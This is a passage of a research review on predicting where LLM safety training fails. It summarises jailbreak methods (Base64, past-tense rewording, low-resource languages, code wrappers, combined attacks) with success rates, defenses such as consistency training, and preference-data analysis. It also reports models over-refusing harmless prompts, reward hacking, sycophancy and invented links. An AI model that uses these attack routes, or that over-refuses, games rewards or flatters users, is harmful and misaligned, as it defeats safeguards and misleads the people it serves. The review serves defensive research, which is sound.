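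The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, which may flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Each of the six models in the union may also flag 1%, so the union may flag up to 6%. A lead for the single model is therefore strong evidence for variety, while a small lead for the union is only weak evidence against it. For scheming, the single model leads in all six base models tested. But variety can also lower recall. For the controlling assistant, recall with Gemma 2 27B fell from 84.7% with the original data to 81.5% with all six other failures added, at the same false alarm threshold. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

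They also tried adding a measure of how unusual each conversation is. The combined score is

guard score + λ · distance from the training data

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. For the distance, they used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activity, perplexity, or both. The published average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, where recall was already about 91%. Over the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1% and 39.2%.

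This is direct evidence that distance from the training data helps predict where a safety model will fail. But the distance does not distinguish dangerous unfamiliar conversations from safe ones. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to compute the distance reduced this to 7.6% without changing average recall. The distances also missed some kinds of unseen failures almost entirely. Recall on insecure code was at most 2% with all of these combinations, probably because a few dangerous lines hardly change the average for a whole conversation.

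### Variety in the answers

The experiments above mostly vary the requests. Refusals are usually much less varied, and a developer can change them without collecting any new requests. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, paired one set of harmful requests with four sets of refusals:

1. a single fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
2. a random choice from ten fixed sentences
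3. refusals that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for each request
4. the same written refusals in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, after a round of ordinary instruction training. Models trained on more varied refusals gave safe answers more often. The researchers then trained the models further on either harmful answers or ordinary instruction data. When models started from the same level of safety, those trained on narrower refusals lost it faster in both cases.

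Their theory gives a reason. Let p be the probability that the model will give a safe answer. Let aᵢ be the probability of the next token i if the answer turns out to be safe, bᵢ the same probability if it turns out to be unsafe, and tᵢ the share of training answers that have token i at that point. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, one training step changes p by an amount proportional to

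p(1 − p) · [ −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)tᵢ ]

The last sum is the effect of the training data. The other two terms, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, depend only on the model. Σ aᵢ² is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token, and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. For a model that is safe 90% of the time, the term that pulls it back toward unsafe answers is −0.9 with one opening and −0.09 with ten.

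This explanation applies most directly to later training on unrelated data, where the last sum is close to zero. It explains less well why varied refusals worked better during the safety training itself. Once the model's refusals match the training data, narrow refusals also make the last sum larger, and in this simple case that increase more than cancels the stronger rebound.

The experiment didn't test generalization to unseen requests, because the training and test requests both came from the full HEx-PHI benchmark. The four sets also differ in more than variety, because a refusal that Qwen3-8B writes for a particular request can mention what is wrong with that request, unlike a fixed sentence. Comparing one fixed sentence with ten avoids this second problem.

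Real refusal data is closer to the narrow end of this range. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how varied the wording was in about 100,000 answers from each of several datasets. Distinct word pairs made up 4.8% of all word pairs in WildJailbreak, 10.3% and 15.2% in two other safety datasets, and 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The researchers suspect that models memorize the standard phrases and repeat them in reply to harmless requests.

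To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. False refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the set and 97% when it made up all of it. The 63% baseline is surprisingly high, so the trend is more informative than the individual rates. Because the experiment changed the number of safety examples but not how varied their refusals were, it can't show that repetition, rather than the number of refusals, caused the problem.

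Liu and colleagues changed the training method but kept the refusals the same. They added a term to the loss that depends on how the model's internal activity varies between examples. A Llama-3.2-1B model's score for answering harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on most safety tests also improved. It is unclear why this works, because they describe the term in the abstract as a penalty on activity that varies in only a few directions, but the formula rewards such activity. They did not try more varied refusals, so the result is not evidence that these would fail. It shows that over-refusal depends on the training method as well as the data, so a forecast has to account for both.

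### Choosing a few safety examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on ordinary data and add a few safety examples to preserve its earlier safety training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which examples to add. Their initial pool of 2,483 safety examples included refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. A mixture of all four types is more varied but contains fewer of these refusals.

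The main experiment trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced across harm categories | Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only | Most typical of each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
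| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The number of examples mattered much more than which ones were chosen. Going from 50 to 1,000 random examples reduced attack success by 44 points, while the choice of examples changed it by about ten points at most. Balancing the categories helped a little at every size, but usually by less than the uncertainty in the random results. Restricting the balanced set to refusals of harmful requests helped more.

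The advantage of careful selection almost disappeared at 1,000 examples. One likely reason is that a random sample of that size contains 40% of the pool, so it already covers nearly every category. Variety within a category also seems to matter (last column). The most typical examples, those closest to the average embedding of their category, worked well in a set of 100 but did worse than random examples in sets of 500 and 1,000. A large set of typical examples leaves out the unusual requests. Pham and colleagues ran this method only once at each size, so the pattern is tentative.

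Over-refusal also rose with the number of safety examples. A developer who can get the same protection from 150 well-chosen examples as from 200 random ones may therefore prefer the smaller set.

### Why the results disagree

The effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of quantity. Suppose a developer has 500 examples on each of six topics. A model trained on all six topics sees 3,000 examples, while a model trained on one sees 500, so any gain may come entirely from the extra examples. A fair comparison needs 3,000 examples on a single topic, but many of those may be near copies of one another. Rewriting 500 requests in six attack styles also produces 3,000 prompts, but it adds no new kinds of harm. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about variety, even for the same model.

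Pham and colleagues' results suggest that choosing varied examples matters most when there are few examples. This fits the weak effect of variety in Egida, but TRIDENT found a clear effect with 3,000 examples, so the number of examples can't explain the whole disagreement.

The results probably also differ because the studies started with different kinds of models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues began with chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. The Egida training set left out weapons and drugs, but the models' earlier safety training almost certainly covered them, so a narrow dataset may have been enough to strengthen existing refusals on those topics. Wu and colleagues began with a base model, which had to learn what to refuse mostly from the 3,000 examples. Repeating the Egida comparison with base models would test this explanation.

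TRIDENT and MOOD also differ in their tests. TRIDENT's mixture of tactics had its largest advantage on tests that used one of those tactics. This is a benefit of coverage, since a narrow dataset containing the right tactic might have done as well. MOOD comes closer to measuring the effect of variety itself, because the union shows how much the most similar failure contributes. Its mixed results suggest that a developer can't expect variety to help equally with every new kind of failure.

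MOOD, however, tests classifiers. A guard model only has to recognize what is wrong with a finished conversation, while a chat model has to decide what to write. The threshold also fixes how often a guard model raises false alarms on familiar conversations, so recall in MOOD can't rise just because the model flags more of them. Attacks on a chat model, by contrast, can succeed less often just because the model refuses too many requests.

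## Jailbreaks that exposed gaps in safety training

The experiments on Egida and MOOD held out attacks and failures the researchers already knew about. Jailbreaks that worked on finished models are a harder test of a forecasting measure, because developers had trained those models to resist attacks and still missed these ones. For each jailbreak, a forecaster can ask whether a measure of diversity, coverage or distance would have revealed the gap before training.

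Most of the companies involved keep their safety data private, so outsiders cannot calculate the measures on it. The judgments below about which measure would have revealed a gap are inferences, except where a named study reports a measurement.

### Mismatched generalization and encoded requests

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety data, so a model learns to interpret many forms of request that its safety data leaves out.

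Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They tested it on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming. In plain text, GPT-4 answered 3% of them harmfully and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the attack put both the request and the answer in Base64, the rates were 34% and 38%. Encoding only the request gave 9% and 0%, so a developer who measured only the distance between requests would have missed the effect of encoding the answer.

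The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests harmfully because it could not read them, and 91% of its replies were confused or off topic. A gap in the data therefore matters only if the model can understand the requests that fall into it, and a score calculated from the data alone does not measure that ability. Models can also read more forms of request as they improve, so a dataset that covers every form one model can read may leave gaps for the next. *Jailbroken* noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow a simple letter-shifting cipher but that a successor might. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested models under 28 jailbreaks and found that more capable ones could decode more of the disguised inputs.

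A distance measure may not flag Base64, even though it looks nothing like ordinary text. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that text which looks strange to people may not be far from ordinary text for a model that can decode its meaning. In the one relevant measurement, from *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), the average perplexity of attack prompts was about 1,098 for translations into Zulu, 87 for Base64, and 60 for rewrites by a language model. The rewrites had a standard deviation of 184, so perplexity would pick out most of the Zulu prompts but could hardly separate Base64 from the rewrites. The developer would also have to measure single requests, since encoded ones are probably too rare in ordinary traffic to change an average.

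### A change of tense

Rewording harmful requests in the past tense got GPT-4o to answer most of them. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. According to a GPT-4 judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests and 88% for the reworded ones. Two other judges put the rate for reworded requests at 65% and 73%.

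A single attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests, so repeated attempts explain only part of the rise. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, 20 independent attempts would have succeeded on nearly every one, so some requests must have been consistently harder. The attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, possibly because those requests contain more obvious warning words.

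Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense on every model. The future-tense success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53%. The researchers suggest that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as harmless. A developer could check the first explanation by counting how many requests in the data use each tense.

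They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
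| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The gap closed quickly, which suggests that missing examples had caused it. But once it closed completely, the model also refused at least 22% of the harmless requests. The same model reworded both the training and test requests, so the experiment shows that refusals generalized to new harmful requests in the past tense, but it does not show whether they would generalize to other rewordings.

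The measures in the earlier sections probably would not have flagged this gap. Changing the tense alters few words and keeps the topic, so it should barely move the request's embedding, and radius coverage would count the reworded request as covered. A radius small enough to exclude it would also exclude many rewordings that the model handles well. A grid would reveal the gap only if the developer had listed tense as a dimension. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that models internally represent past-tense and present-tense requests differently. If they are right, a distance based on the model's internal activity might work better than one based on a general embedding, but they did not test this.

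The attack still worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, succeeding on 84% of requests for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific. No one seems to have published a test of the past-tense attack on models from 2025 or 2026. Other known jailbreaks work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), known jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three recent models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

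Models may have become more resistant to known attacks partly because developers trained on them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates were the weakest attacks on both models. The strongest was a search that adapts to the target's answers, which succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

### Languages

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text on the web, jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a rate below 15% for high-resource languages.

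The gap persists in small open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of them in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The drop from high- to low-resource languages varied by model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma-2-9B and from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

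Aziz and colleagues also looked for the cause. They compared the models' average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in high-resource languages, and used the difference to score every prompt for harmfulness. In low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But the scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range where the models refuse. Artificially raising the score restored many of the refusals. The models' internal activity therefore often reflected the harm even when they didn't refuse, which may be why a few examples in a language were often enough to correct the threshold of a classifier based on the score.

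Evidence on commercial models is mixed. Faruna (2026) reports in *LSR* that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. This is weak evidence because the study used only 14 requests per language, and the English requests were blunt while the others came with a cultural or historical pretext. The classifier used to detect refusals also searched for English phrases, so it could have missed refusals in other languages.

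*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating a request into a low-resource language no longer works well as a jailbreak on its own. Part of this apparent safety came from poor machine translation, since using human translators raised success rates by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. Spreading a request over several turns still worked in 53% to 84% of English tests, depending on the model.

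Language gaps should be among the easiest to predict. Language is an obvious dimension to include in a grid, and the Zulu figures suggest that perplexity would also detect these gaps, though a multilingual embedding might not.

### Code

Ren and colleagues hid harmful requests in code that the model had to complete. They tried three versions, each less like ordinary language than the last, on eight models. The attack's average success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78%. This resembles a test of whether distance from ordinary language predicts attack success, although the order comes from how they built the versions, not from a measured distance.

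The trend also failed for some models. The attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 33% to 88% and then fell to 54%, because the model often failed to follow the task in the third version. Distance from the safety data seems to make an attack stronger only while the model can still follow the request. A forecast based on distance alone would have been wrong about the third version on Llama-2-7B.

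Using a less common programming language widened the gap further. Switching from Python to Go raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%, a difference that a grid with a single value for "code" would have missed. *CodeMimicry* (2026) describes safety generalization as still lagging for code completion, so the problem has outlasted these models.

Most distance measures should place code far from a refusal dataset written in ordinary sentences. But a developer who compares requests with all the fine-tuning data would probably miss the gap, because that data usually includes plenty of harmless code. To find the gap, the developer has to compare them only with the harmful requests in that data.

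### Partial patches and combined attacks

Training a model to refuse one type of jailbreak can leave it vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play format itself, not just harmful content.

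Training against a single weakness may even fail to cover all its forms. Models sometimes answer a harmful request that breaks off mid-sentence, because they tend to finish the sentence before refusing. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) sorted the phrases that invite such a continuation into nine types and trained a Llama 3 model to refuse prompts with three of them. Attack success fell clearly for only one of the three. Among the six types left out of training, attacks became less successful for one and somewhat more successful for most of the others.

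Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to react to a distinctive phrase, and could not do so with phrases that are common in harmless text. Grid coverage would have been misleading because it would have counted all three trained types as covered. The same training also made Qwen3-4B give more harmful answers. Qwen3-4B usually reinterprets a dangerous prompt in a safe way instead of refusing, and the researchers think the new refusal style conflicted with this behavior.

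Safety training also often fails to cover combinations of jailbreak techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeeded in one of seven harm categories (14.3%) with one technique and in five (71.4%) with three. These percentages are coarse because there were only seven categories. Two of the techniques together also succeeded in five categories, so the third added nothing measurable.

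In *Jailbroken*, an attack on Claude v1.3 that combined Base64 with two techniques based on competing objectives succeeded on at least four requests that resisted each technique alone. The combination succeeded on 21 of the 32 requests, while the three techniques used separately succeeded on 12, 5 and 0, which is at most 17 different requests. On GPT-4, the separate successes could account for all of the combination's successes.

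A grid that assigns each example to one technique cannot show this gap. Adding combinations to the grid would help, but 20 techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to cover with enough examples in every topic and language. Developers therefore have to train on some combinations and hope that this protects against others. WildJailbreak's multi-tactic prompts are an attempt at such training.

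### Patching from a few examples

If developers cannot predict every gap, they can try to close each one soon after someone finds it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies. For each strategy, they had a language model write up to 1,000 attacks similar to one successful example, then compared five defenses that used these attacks. The best defense fine-tuned a guard model that screens requests before they reach the main model.

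This reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on new requests using the same strategies, and by more than 15 on unseen variants of them. For example, the cipher attacks in the training set used a letter-shifting cipher and numeric character codes, while the unseen variant used Morse code. Without the generated examples, average success over both test sets was about 12%, compared with 1.3% with the full number of them.

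The guard model's refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. But the harmless training and test requests both came from WildChat, so the increase might be larger on requests from other sources.

In the same experiment, a simple classifier trained on embeddings of the same attacks lost more of its effectiveness on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard model did. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that embedding distance can detect simple handwritten jailbreaks almost perfectly, but that attacks designed to adapt to a defense look the same as harmless prompts at any single layer of the model. Distance measures may therefore work best on attacks that developers can already recognize.

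Peng and colleagues showed that a patch can cover close variants of a known attack, but they did not test it on a new kind of attack for which the guard model had been given no examples. The method also requires someone to notice a successful attack first. The researchers consider it less suitable where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

### Consistency training

Another response is to train the model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to do this. The first takes the model's answer to a plain harmful request, usually a refusal, and uses SFT to teach the model to give the same answer to a disguised version. The second trains the model to have similar internal activity on both prompts. Both methods made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to jailbreaks,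 but the first worked better. It uses answers written by the current model, so developers do not have to reuse old refusals that reflect an outdated policy or come from a weaker model.

This method requires a developer to list ways to disguise a request as well as kinds of harm. It suits ciphers and translations, which don't change the right answer, but it is less suited to requests reworded in the past tense, because a real question about history may deserve an answer even when a request for instructions does not.

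Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the method so that the model learns from its own answers to the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the model sees the plain request and scores each token of the answer. Training reduces the average of

log π(token | disguised prompt, answer so far) − log π₀(token | plain prompt, answer so far)

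where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to give a harmful answer, the copy finds that answer very unlikely after the plain request. The difference is then large, and training makes the answer less likely.

They trained three models on 100 harmful requests, with disguises that an attacking model had written, and tested them on 100 other requests. Existing attacks of the same type succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training. Afterward, the rate was at most 4% with the earlier SFT method and 1% with the new one. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each model separately. It succeeded on 97% of the requests on average without a defense, on about 5% with the earlier method and on almost none with the new one. (The abstract gives the earlier method a much worse result, which does not match the detailed figures.)

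The earlier method reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on three tests of general ability and made it refuse more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's general ability.

These results show that the training carried over to new requests and to wordings that an attacker had optimized against the model. They are weaker evidence that it carries over to new kinds of disguise. The fixed tests used the same type of attack as the training data, and the new attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, probably would not discover an unusual cipher or translate well into Khmer.

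Consistency training also depends on how the model handles the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models with planted flaws. Matching internal activity reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) by 55 percentage points on average, but increased sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) by 19 points. A developer therefore needs to check the model's answers to plain requests before using them as the standard for disguised ones.

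## Finding what preference data will teach

Measures of diversity, coverage and distance mostly describe the requests in a dataset. A model trained on preference data learns from the difference between two answers to the same request, so a forecast of what it will learn has to start from the traits that the chosen answers share and the rejected ones lack. Some of these traits are accidental, and some of the accidental ones affect safety.

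### How the pairs are made

In most synthetic preference data, several models answer each prompt and a strong model judges the answers. The cheaper method mentioned earlier needs no judge, because the developer pairs a larger model with a smaller one from the same family and always marks the larger model's answer as chosen. Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3's preference training, contains about 260,000 pairs made with both methods.

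Both methods reward unintended traits. A judge looking for the more helpful answer may choose one that complies with a harmful request over one that refuses. Without a judge, any habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks will be more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

The labels are also noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so this doesn't prove that the other labels are wrong. But when two answers are about equally good, a model trained on the pair can learn mostly about differences other than quality.

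### How an unintended trait enters the reward

Preference training tries to raise a reward r without moving the model too far from where it started. The constant β sets the penalty for moving. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the best trade-off is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus tilts the starting model toward answers with a high reward. In DPO, the labels imply the reward, which is the one that best explains which answers won.

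*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) treats this reward as a sum of terms, one for each trait. If an unintended trait adds λ to the reward of every answer that has it, the formula multiplies the probability of those answers by an extra exp(λ/β) before rescaling. When λ equals β, this factor is about 2.7, so a trait that appeared in 10% of the starting model's answers rises to about 23%, other things being equal. The sum assumes that the traits are independent, but they often aren't. When the researchers trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, it usually used less of the other kinds too.

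Compliance with unsafe requests can enter the reward in the same way. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with unsafe prompts. In 300 of them, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. In 100, the reverse is true, and in the other 600, both answers comply or both refuse. The net signal toward compliance is (300 − 100) / 1,000 = +0.2, whatever the judge was asked to reward, because DPO uses only the labels.

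The net signal is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. If compliance were the only trait that mattered, the best fit would make the compliant answer win 75% of the 400 pairs that differ. The odds of complying would then rise by a factor of 3^(1/β), so at β = 1, a model that complied with 10% of unsafe prompts before training would comply with 25% afterward. In practice, other traits explain some of the labels, and training usually stops before it reaches the best fit.

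### Searching a dataset for unintended traits

A developer will count compliant answers only if they already suspect a problem. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a method to search for traits nobody has listed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusal or bold text.

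The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B supervised fine-tuning on Dolci's instruction data and trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the result. They then analyzed the preference pairs in five steps:

1. Cluster the features that tend to be active in the same texts, since one behavior is often spread over several narrow features. This gave 814 feature clusters.
2. Run the pairs through the model and group those whose answers activate similar features, ignoring which answer was chosen. This gave 512 groups of pairs.
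3. For each pair and each feature cluster, take the share of features active only in the chosen answer and subtract the share active only in the rejected one.
4. Compare the average of this difference inside each group with the average over all other pairs. If it is higher inside the group, the labels there favor that concept more than elsewhere.
5. Split the dataset in half, repeat the comparison on each half, and keep only the results with the same sign in both.

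The second step doesn't use the labels, which avoids circular reasoning. Grouping pairs by how their chosen and rejected answers differ would guarantee finding such differences within the groups. The fourth step corrects for traits of the whole dataset. Longer answers activate more features, for example, so if chosen answers are usually longer, almost every concept will seem to be rewarded.

The split-half check is fairly weak by itself. A difference that is pure noise will have the same sign in both halves half the time, and 512 groups and 814 clusters allow more than 400,000 comparisons. The researchers therefore rank the surviving results by the smaller of the two half-dataset effects, which favors differences that are large in both halves. Neither the check nor the ranking can detect an error that affects both halves equally.

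A second version of the method clusters the features that occur in prompts, picks out the prompts that express each cluster most strongly, and tests whether their chosen and rejected answers differ in an unusual way. This can reveal whether the data rewards refusing unsafe prompts or refusing harmless requests for advice, two kinds of refusal that a count over the whole dataset would combine.

### What training on Dolci did

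To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after this training and measured how the features of its answers changed. The predictions matched the actual changes with an R-squared of 0.9 for the first version of the method and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. The researchers think the second version did worse because many prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

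Both figures come from prompts in the same dataset, so they do not by themselves show that the changes carry over to new traffic. They also measure changes in features, which a developer can't convert directly into a rate of harmful answers.

Safety benchmarks are a better test of transfer. The method had found groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests were set in fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* quotes one that asks a rogue AI in an invented world to find a drug dealer. The researchers then tested four models before and after DPO. Three were trained on Dolci, and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, was trained on an earlier dataset of 337,000 pairs. In the table, "filtered" means DPO without the 5% of pairs that most strongly favored compliance over refusal. All figures are percentages.

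| Model | Harmful answers: before DPO | After DPO | After filtered DPO | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered: before DPO | After DPO | After filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 |

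After DPO, all four models gave more harmful answers to attack prompts, but they also answered more of the harmless prompts. The data seems to have taught a general tendency to comply. This fits a finding by Sun, Conmy and Engels that safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

The filtered runs are stronger evidence than the correlations, because removing a small set of pairs eliminated the increase in harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers returned to its earlier level in one model and fell well below it in the other three, while the models kept about 40% to 75% of their improvement on harmless prompts. The researchers tried several filters on the two smaller models and reported the best, so those results may slightly overstate the benefit of filtering. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that made Dolci, accepts that pairs of this kind caused part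 of the decline in safety.

The version that starts from prompts found narrower problems. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the number of links in the model's answers rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it, and the model had invented almost all the links that the researchers checked. The model also began to flatter people who asked confused questions about physics. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing for the problem in one group of pairs, where the chosen answers were fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish and the rejected answers politely declined to write it.

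Finding the pairs often didn't prevent the behavior. On a scale from 1 to 7, the fan-fiction score rose from 3.26 to 3.87 with ordinary DPO, and to 3.91 even when the researchers removed the cluster. They later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, so other pairs that rewarded fiction may have amplified a tendency the model already had. Analyzing the preference data alone can miss such causes.

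### Pairs from a single pair of models

When the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) work out how strongly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Suppose the larger model's answers have some trait with probability p_c and the smaller model's with probability p_r. A classifier that sees only this trait, and guesses when the two answers don't differ, picks the chosen answer with accuracy

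½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same models doesn't change this. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics but fewer in coding, the differences may cancel out in the overall figure, but a model trained on the pairs can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

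The same reasoning applies to compliance. If the larger model complies with 36% of unsafe prompts and the smaller one with 16%, the net signal toward compliance is +0.2, as in the earlier example, even though nobody judged any answer for safety. A developer can predict the direction of this signal by testing both models on unsafe prompts before generating any pairs.

Curci and colleagues found large differences in style. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the larger model's answer was longer in 82% of pairs. Answers from two OLMo 2 models barely differed in length, but on mathematics problems a simple classifier could still tell them apart by formatting, with an AUROC of 0.83. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 1.00.

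These shortcuts seem to interfere with learning. The researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and on versions in which a single pair of models had answered the same prompts. The original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Across the models they trained, DPO learned to separate chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on the single-pair data. High training accuracy can therefore be a sign that the labels are too easy to guess.

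This comparison changes both the number of models and the use of a judge. To separate the two effects, the researchers drew answers from nine models without a judge, ranking the models by their benchmark results. The average gain was larger than with single pairs for three of the four models they trained. For Gemma2-2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gains remained well below those from the judged data, so variety among the models solves only part of the problem. All these benchmarks measure abilities such as mathematics and instruction following, and the effect on refusals is still unknown.

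### Why more pairs may not help

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways DPO can learn to rely on an irrelevant trait, even with unlimited data. In the simpler case, the trait is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. In the other, it is equally common in both but correlates with something that matters.

For example, suppose that in half the pairs the chosen answer is much more accurate than the rejected one and also longer. In the other half, it is slightly more accurate and shorter by the same amount. The average difference in length is zero, but a model can still fit the labels better by favoring short answers, because this makes it more confident about the pairs that are close in accuracy. An average of chosen minus rejected, like the net signal in the compliance example, would miss this preference for short answers. Testing within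 groups of similar pairs, as Bhalla and colleagues do, may catch some preferences of this kind.

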